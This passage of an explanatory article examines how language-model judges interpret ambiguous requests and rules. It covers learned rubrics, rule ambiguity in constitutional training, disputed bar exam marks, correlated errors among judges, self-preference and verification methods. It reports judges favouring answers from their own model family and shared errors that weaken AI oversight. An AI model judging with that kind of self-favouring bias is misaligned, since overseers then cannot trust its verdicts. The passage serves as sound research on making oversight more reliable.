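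To close the gap, the researchers built the bank of criteria from about 36,600 pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences:

1. A model looks at a preferred answer and a rejected one, and proposes criteria that tell them apart.
2. The system merges similar criteria into a shared bank.
3. It learns which criteria are relevant to which requests, and how much weight each one deserves.
4. It finds the pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right, and has a model write further inferior answers that are hard to distinguish from the preferred ones.
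5. It derives new criteria from these difficult cases, discards the ones that contribute little, and repeats the process.

For a new request, the system picks six criteria before the judge sees any answers. The score for answer A over answer B is

*F* = sum over the criteria of (relevance to the request × weight × the judge's comparison of A and B)

The comparison runs from −1.25 to 1.25 for each criterion, and a positive total favours A.

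The bank closed 23.8 points of the 24.1-point gap. When the researchers gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so most of the gain depended on knowing how much each criterion mattered. The system learned these weights from other people's choices, which a judge writing its own rubric doesn't have.

The result may be somewhat inflated. *Rubricon* (2026), a later paper on automatic rubrics, lists HelpSteer3 among the sources of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test text, but the bank could still have learned preferences particular to HelpSteer3. The bank also made different mistakes from the experts' rubrics. On 26.8% of the pairs, only one of the two led to the right choice.

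One of these disagreements was over what the user had asked for. The user wanted help polishing a personal statement for graduate school. One answer gave four bullet points of advice, and the other, which was preferred, gave a revised statement. The experts' rubric required a revised text instead of an analysis. The learned criteria favoured the advice because they rewarded clear bullet points and the bank had no criterion for whether an answer had carried out the task.

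Like a self-written reference answer, a self-written rubric could restate the first reading, for example by requiring that no email address appear twice in the customer list. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges with a rubric tend to overlook qualities the rubric leaves out, so it could also make the judge less likely to notice that Beth Hale is missing.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

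Developers also train models to follow general rules, such as those in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. In constitutional training, a model criticises and compares responses according to these rules, so its interpretation of a rule affects what the trained model learns. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure a rule's ambiguity by how much a panel of reasonable judges disagrees when applying it to the same case. They use entropy, which for yes-or-no verdicts is

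*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of judges who find that the response complies with the rule. If ten judges split 5–5,

*D* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

which is the maximum. If they split 9–1,

*D* ≈ 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47

A unanimous panel scores 0. One dissenter in ten therefore takes the score nearly halfway to the maximum.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses 4*p*(1 − *p*) instead, which also gives 1 for an even split but only 0.36 for a 9–1 split. The method also measures indecision, because it asks each rater both whether a rule permits an action and whether it prohibits it. Suppose a school forbids students to use AI for homework, and a student uses it to quiz herself on the course. A rater who answers no to both questions counts as half a vote for compliance. If every rater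 answers this way, the rule gets the maximum score of 1 because none of them can tell what it requires, even though they all gave the same answers.

He et al. had five open models apply 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in more than 85%. One of the two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge for a response such as a cake recipe.

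The researchers tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first was to give every judge the same interpretive method. They wrote 12 methods, including a narrow one based closely on a rule's wording and a broad one based on its purpose. Without instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly, though by different amounts. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or close to highest when the judges had no set method. Many of the 12 methods reduced disagreement about whether a response made unsupported assumptions about the user, but few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

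The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model judged each case 12 times, using a different method each time, while a smaller model proposed new wordings to reduce the disagreement. The table shows the average entropy on 5,000 held-out conversations, with the rules slightly shortened.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
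| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

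Disagreement fell by 72% to 95%, but some of the rules became clearer because they required less. One originally required responses to oppose torture, while the revised version only required them not to condone it. Judges could disagree about whether a cake recipe meets the original rule, but it clearly meets the revised one. A response that ignored a user's praise of torture might also pass the revised rule and fail the original, although most of the seven people who compared the wordings found no substantial change in meaning.

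Low entropy is a poor goal by itself, since a rule that every response satisfies would score a perfect 0. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. All 12 interpreters were the same model with different instructions, so other models might still interpret the new wordings differently.

Testing a rule on cases is still much better than asking a model how ambiguous the rule looks. Dong and colleagues wrote some policies that sounded decisive but divided raters, and others that sounded vague but that raters agreed on. A model's direct ratings did not distinguish the two kinds, but scores based on cases did, even with simulated raters. A developer could test a word like "helpful" this way before giving it to a judge.

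### Questions that people leave open on purpose

Some disagreements about a rule may be worth keeping. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a model gives a single answer to a question with several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally debate it. Diplomats, for instance, draft vague clauses so that states with different interests can sign the same agreement. A model asked what such a clause means might choose one side's interpretation and present it as the plain meaning.

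Their example of a judge is OpenAI's method for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, in which a model grades answers using terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". People from different political traditions disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate. The judge's score depends on which view it adopts, but the score looks like a measurement and hides that choice. Defining the terms would only partly help. A developer can specify that "harmful" includes emotional harm, but the judge must still decide how much distress counts as harm.

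Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreement among judges as noise, because judges who differ over what benefits humanity may hold different but defensible moral positions. Even if every judge agreed, the problem would remain and be harder to see, since, as they rightly argue, agreement does not make a reading legitimate.

A judge that has to pass or fail a response must apply some reading of the rule. If the rule is vague, the judge chooses that reading without anyone seeing the choice, and may choose differently from one response to the next. If the developers instead write that a response must not condone torture, anyone who thinks it should actively oppose torture can see the choice and object. He and colleagues point out that legal systems can rely on broad rules partly because procedures such as appeals control how judges interpret them, while constitutional training has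 nothing comparable.

This is a good reason to state the reading, provided that people can see it and have it changed. The rewriting experiment alone would not meet that condition, because a program chose each wording mainly for the agreement it produced. People later checked whether the meaning had shifted, but nobody decided what the rule should mean.

Vagueness may also do less to bring people together than the diplomatic example suggests. Dong and colleagues examined two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. But the researchers used simulated raters to measure ambiguity, and public discussions differ from treaty negotiations, in which the parties have to sign an agreement.

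A judge can sometimes avoid choosing a single reading of a vague rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system passes the case to the people who write the policy. A model checking its own answer could similarly try several definitions of "helpful". The definitions would have to differ in meaning, not just wording, because a model's repeated attempts often follow the same reading.

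### An exam answer worth 1 or 8

Experts can disagree about the right verdict even when they have detailed written criteria. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar examination. Every marker received the question, the official grading regulation, a correct answer and the candidate's answer.

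The regulation sets a mark out of 10 for the conclusion and reasoning combined. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the correct conclusion but did not cite Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith and is decisive in the official answer. The regulation does not specify how serious such an omission is.

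| Marker | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

The markers in the table all noticed the missing citation. On the first answer, Examiner A thought the omission made the reasoning unusable. Examiners B and C gave credit because the candidate had discussed good faith, even though they hadn't named the section. Both positions are consistent with the regulation, so we cannot call either mark an error without adding a rule that the Bar Council did not write.

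The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models in the table. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 and 0.79. The examiners were therefore nearly as consistent as the models except on points the regulation didn't cover. The values are uncertain with so few answers, but there is little sign that the examiners were careless.

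Of the 26 models, 22 gave the disputed answers an average of 5 or more, which the researchers count as agreeing with Examiners B and C. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano gave marks close to Examiner A's (5.5, 1 and 0.5), and no model agreed with A on all three answers. The lenient group included both strong and weak models, such as Claude 4.6 Opus, which had scored 20 out of 30 on the same examination, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which had scored 8.

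These models did not exactly reproduce the majority's reading. On the first answer, the three models in the table called the reasoning acceptable, while B and C called it good. The models' marks of 5.5 or 6 are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, a mark that no examiner would have given.

Three examiners are also too few to show how common A's position is. If a third of all examiners held it, the chance that none of 26 judges drawn independently from the same population would share it is about 1 in 38,000. If one examiner in 20 held it, the chance is about 1 in 4. Language models are not independent draws, but the comparison shows that their near-unanimity is remarkable only if a fair number of examiners would side with A.

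For most of the 15 answers, it is reasonable to look for one right mark, give or take a point or two. But if a developer picks the judge that agrees best with the examiners' average, that judge will usually side with B and C on the three disputed answers and apply their view to every candidate who omits a citation. A more useful judge would report that the first answer deserves 7 or 8 if the missing section is a minor flaw, and at most 1 if it makes the reasoning unusable. The Bar Council could then decide which it is and add the decision to the regulation.

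## Whether another model supplies an independent reading

Developers who distrust a model's verdict on its own work often have a different model judge it. This can help. The GPT reviewers in the BOBA-Bench experiment accepted far fewer wrong programs when another model had written them. But a new judge with no output of its own to favour may still interpret the task the same way the first model did. It will catch the first model's misreadings only where it would have read the task differently.

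An open choice is harder, as with the 1,000 people who send the same request, 700 meaning emails and 300 meaning people. A second model that matched customers by email 90% of the time would do no better than the first model rereading the request afresh. If it matched by email only 40% of the time, it would approve 360 of the 900 email versions and 60 of the 100 others. It would be useless as a filter, because 36% of the approved lists would follow the wrong reading, slightly more than with no review. But it would object to 580 lists, compared with 180 for the first model rereading the request. For an open choice, then, a different model is useful mainly because its objections could alert someone to the second reading.

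### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. *Error consistency* corrects for this:

*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. In an invented example, two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 74 questions and both are wrong on 14, so they agree on 88%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on

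0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

which gives *k* = (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.63.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore introduced CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which requires the same option and can use the probability that each model gives to every option. Suppose we know only the chosen options, and the models chose the same wrong one on 9 of the 14 questions they both failed. Observed agreement falls to 83%. Unrelated wrong answers would coincide a third of the time, so

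Chance agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 65.3%

CAPA = (0.83 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.51

A score of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

A judge's approval is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the first model. If the second model approves answers that match its own, it approves 74 of the first model's 80 right answers (92.5%) and 9 of the 20 wrong ones (45%), a likelihood ratio of about 2. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, it would approve 80% of the right answers and about 7% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 12.

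Goel and colleagues measured how similar nine judges were to 39 models on multiple-choice versions of 8,707 difficult questions, then had the judges mark the models' free-text answers without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, even after adjustment for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

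*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% across 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

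Some of this may reflect the questions more than the models. Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Even so, the problem remains for someone choosing a judge, because if every strong model misreads a sentence in the same way, none of them will catch the error.

### Panels and other kinds of judge

A close relative of the author is a poor choice of judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

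Family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the vote and the other judges gave them 54.4%, so Qwen's self-preference was 7.6 points. Self-preference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen's self-preference is 16 points, largely because its answers were better, and Yi, whose answers were weakest, shows almost none.

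The estimated preference barely changed when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. It shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, so familiar style may account for much of it. Changing the mix of model families on the panel altered 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel.

A balanced panel spreads family preferences evenly, but it can't remove errors that all the families make. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth, using a formula that comes to

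Effective judges = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between two judges' errors]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, this would happen on less than 0.1%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models amount to 3.5 effective judges, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

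Judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. The comparison used 5,003 items that people had also judged. On Jev's 84 most confident rating-scale mistakes, the language models gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected from their habits on similar items. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

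One possible cause is that the judges' written criteria left out conventions the human raters may have followed, and most judges filled that gap in the same way. On essays by English learners, people put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while neither the language models nor Jev put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory. The Decider doesn't fit it, because one version of the Decider agreed with the human ratings on those essays about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

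Some of the mistakes may also be defensible. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes were on items the raters disagreed on. The judges may have taken the same side as each other, as most of the models did with the disputed Thai exam answers. A developer who saw only the panel's verdicts would not learn that the raters had disagreed.

### Disagreement as a warning

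In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system combines the programs' outputs, for example by majority vote. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents produce 48 versions of a program that earlier researchers had used for such experiments, and ran them on a million random inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once:

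3 × (387 ÷ 1,000,000)² × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.45

Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This is some of the most direct evidence that different agents can fail together where a text is unclear. Voting still removed two-thirds of the failures, so it is worth doing. But a vote returns only the winning output, and a developer would also need to see the minority's output to notice the gap in the specification.

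Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used disagreement as a warning instead. They wanted to catch confident errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time and repeated sampling finds nothing amiss. They compared two measures:

Own spread = 1 − average similarity among one model's answers

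Total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between that model's answers and the answers of a group of models

The difference between the total uncertainty and a model's own spread is the disagreement that only the other models reveal. Suppose a model matches customers by email every time, so its own spread is 0. If one model in its group of five always matches by name and address and the rest match by email, the total uncertainty is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If all five match by email, the total is 0 and the ambiguity goes undetected.

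The group was five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The researchers took two answers from each, or ten from a single model, so that both measures used the same number of samples. They tested both measures on ten tasks, including factual questions, mathematics, translation and summaries, and another model marked the answers. On every task, total uncertainty was better on average at separating right answers from wrong ones. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.15, on questions that require several facts. In a separate test on short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the least spread, other models disagreed clearly more with the wrong ones than with the right ones.

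The method works poorly when a task has many good answers, as summarising does, because the models then differ even when all of them are right. Hamidieh and colleagues treat this as a limitation, which it is for finding errors, but it could help with finding ambiguity, since a developer would want to know if a request could correctly produce two different customer lists. Someone would still have to inspect the lists to tell a second reading from a mistake. The researchers also warn that models with similar training may agree too readily.

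It is unclear how often another model would supply the missing reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that two models may produce different subsets of the valid answers to one question, so a second model might supply a reading the first missed. But *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models leaned strongly towards one interpretation of an ambiguous sentence after training to follow instructions. If they all lean the same way, adding models won't help. It may be cheaper to ask one model to list the readings, since a model can omit readings it is able to answer. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) reports that even models able to answer every reading separately gave all the answers to only 12% to 28% of ambiguous questions.

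### Describing the output without seeing the request

Another remedy limits what each judge sees. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied it to formal specifications, which state what a program must guarantee in a language that software can check. A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what the user wanted. For example, if a user asks for a program that sorts a list and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

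The direct check is to show a model the request and the specification and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues worried that a model that had just read "sort a list" would expect the specification to describe sorting and see what it expected. Their tool, claimcheck, splits the work between two calls:

1. A model reads the specification, without the request, and describes in plain English what it guarantees.
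2. A judge compares this description with the request, without seeing the specification, and either confirms the match or names the discrepancy.

In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array. The specification had a wrong index, and the first model wrote that the result contained all elements except the last. The judge then had the request and this description, both in English, and they plainly disagreed.

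The test set had 3,234 pairs of a request and a specification, covering short programs in one formal language (Dafny) and mathematical theorems in three others (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq). Researchers usually make faulty specifications by altering correct ones, which lets a judge score well just by spotting signs of editing. To prevent this, about a third of the pairs were controls, with specifications rewritten but unchanged in meaning. For the programs, software proved that each rewrite was equivalent to the original.

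The score in the table is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones rejected. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the request and specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
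| Judge sees the request, description and specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck: judge sees the request and description | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because claimcheck's judge had the same list. Most of claimcheck's advantage over it came from accepting more faithful specifications. On Lean, claimcheck rejected fewer of the unfaithful ones (88.4%, down from 95.9%). So the gain does not come mainly from catching errors that a judge had rationalized, although the argument for hiding the request might suggest that it would. A test in which the describing model saw the request supports that argument better. The judge's rejection rate for unfaithful specifications then fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, presumably because the descriptions echoed the request.

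Both models in the main test were Claude models, and using Gemini 3.7 Flash for both jobs instead of only for judging changed its scores by at most 1.1 points. The information given to each call seems to have mattered more than using different companies' models for the two jobs. The method also helps strong judges less. When the judge was given both the specification and the description, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained up to 27.5 points over the plain direct check, while Gemini scored within a point of the direct check with the list.

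Other results favour the direct check. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) found that a direct judge detected 63.3% of unfaithful formal statements, compared with 58.9% for translating the statements back into English, when both wrongly flagged 3% of faithful ones. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study in which back-translation also did worse, and argue that their controls make the comparison fairer. The quality of the descriptions probably matters too, since a vague one omits details that a direct judge could still see.

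For the customer list, the first model might describe the code as "keeps the first row for each email address". This helps by stating the hidden choice. But the judge must still decide whether the description matches "remove the duplicate customers", and a judge that takes duplicates to mean shared email addresses will confirm that it does. The tool has no verdict for ambiguous requests, and its test set did not include them as a separate category.

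### When a round trip preserves the wrong reading

A *round trip* goes from the request to a formal version, back to English, and then to a second formal version. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law and used a logic solver to check whether the two formal versions were equivalent. When they weren't, a model diagnosed which translation had gone wrong and repaired it.

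The solver never sees the original rule, so it cannot tell whether the first translation was faithful. If the first translation drops a condition, an accurate English description will lack it too, and so will the second formal version. The two will match. The customer request would go the same way:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Request | "Remove the duplicate customers from this list" |
| First program | Keeps the first row for each email address |
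| Description | "Keep the first row for each email address" |
| Second program | Keeps the first row for each email address |

The word "duplicate" disappears at the first step, and the remaining steps only show that the model can describe its program accurately. A better description makes the two programs more likely to match, whichever reading the first program followed. In claimcheck, by contrast, the judge compares the description with the original request, so it could flag a mismatch between them.

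Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They used a separate language model to compare each rule with its English description. It flagged a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed the round trip and 29% of those that failed, so passing is some evidence of faithfulness. The percentages are rough because the separate model also makes mistakes.

Comparing the description with the source can also fail. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a theorem about an infinite set of complex numbers that the source listed in order of absolute value. The formal version listed them by real part, which made its assumptions contradictory. A judge nevertheless called the English description faithful. A mechanical check caught the problem by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and finding that the proof still worked, since anything follows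 from a contradiction.

In their other case, the source itself was wrong. It claimed a bound that, for the function *e*ᶻ, would require

|*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|²

for some fixed *C* and every small *z*. This is impossible, because dividing by |*z*|² gives *C* ≥ 1/|*z*|, which grows without limit as *z* approaches 0. The formal version translated the false claim faithfully, and all the model-based checks accepted it. Only a numerical test found the counterexample. Mathematics allows such tests because a false theorem can conflict with a calculation, but no calculation could show which customer list the user wanted.

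Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness allows for more than one acceptable reading. They imagine a probability distribution over the formal versions that competent readers would accept, and call a candidate ε-faithful if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it is equivalent to a version drawn from that distribution. If 70% of the probability were on matching by email and 30% on matching by name and address, the email version would be ε-faithful only if ε were at least 0.3. But their method does not construct the distribution, and they state that the method does not certify that the original statement is unambiguous.

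### What each remedy can detect

The table applies the remedies to three faults in the customer list. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, because the studies did not test these cases.

| Remedy | Slip: treats "Hale@family" and "hale@family" as different | Misreading: merges everyone with the same surname | Open choice: matches by email without saying so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model judges the list | Yes, if it checks the addresses carefully | Yes, unless it shares the misreading | Only if it thinks of the other reading and mentions it |
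| Several models make the list and a program compares the results | Yes, unless all make the same slip | Yes, unless all share the misreading | Yes, if at least one uses the other reading |
| A model describes the code without seeing the request, and a judge compares the two | Only if the description mentions capital letters | Yes, if the judge finds the surname rule unreasonable | Only if the judge notices that the request never mentions email |
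| Round trip | Only if the description omits the detail and the second program handles capitals differently | No, if the description is accurate | No, if the description is accurate |

Of these remedies, only comparing several models' lists can expose an open choice even if no judge thinks of it. But the comparison works only if the readings give different results on the data, as they do for a list that includes the Hales.

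The description may be more useful to the user than to a second model. A user who reads "keeps the first row for each email address, so people who share an address count as one customer" can object at once, without knowing any code. A second model would have to guess whether the user minds that Beth Hale's row is dropped.
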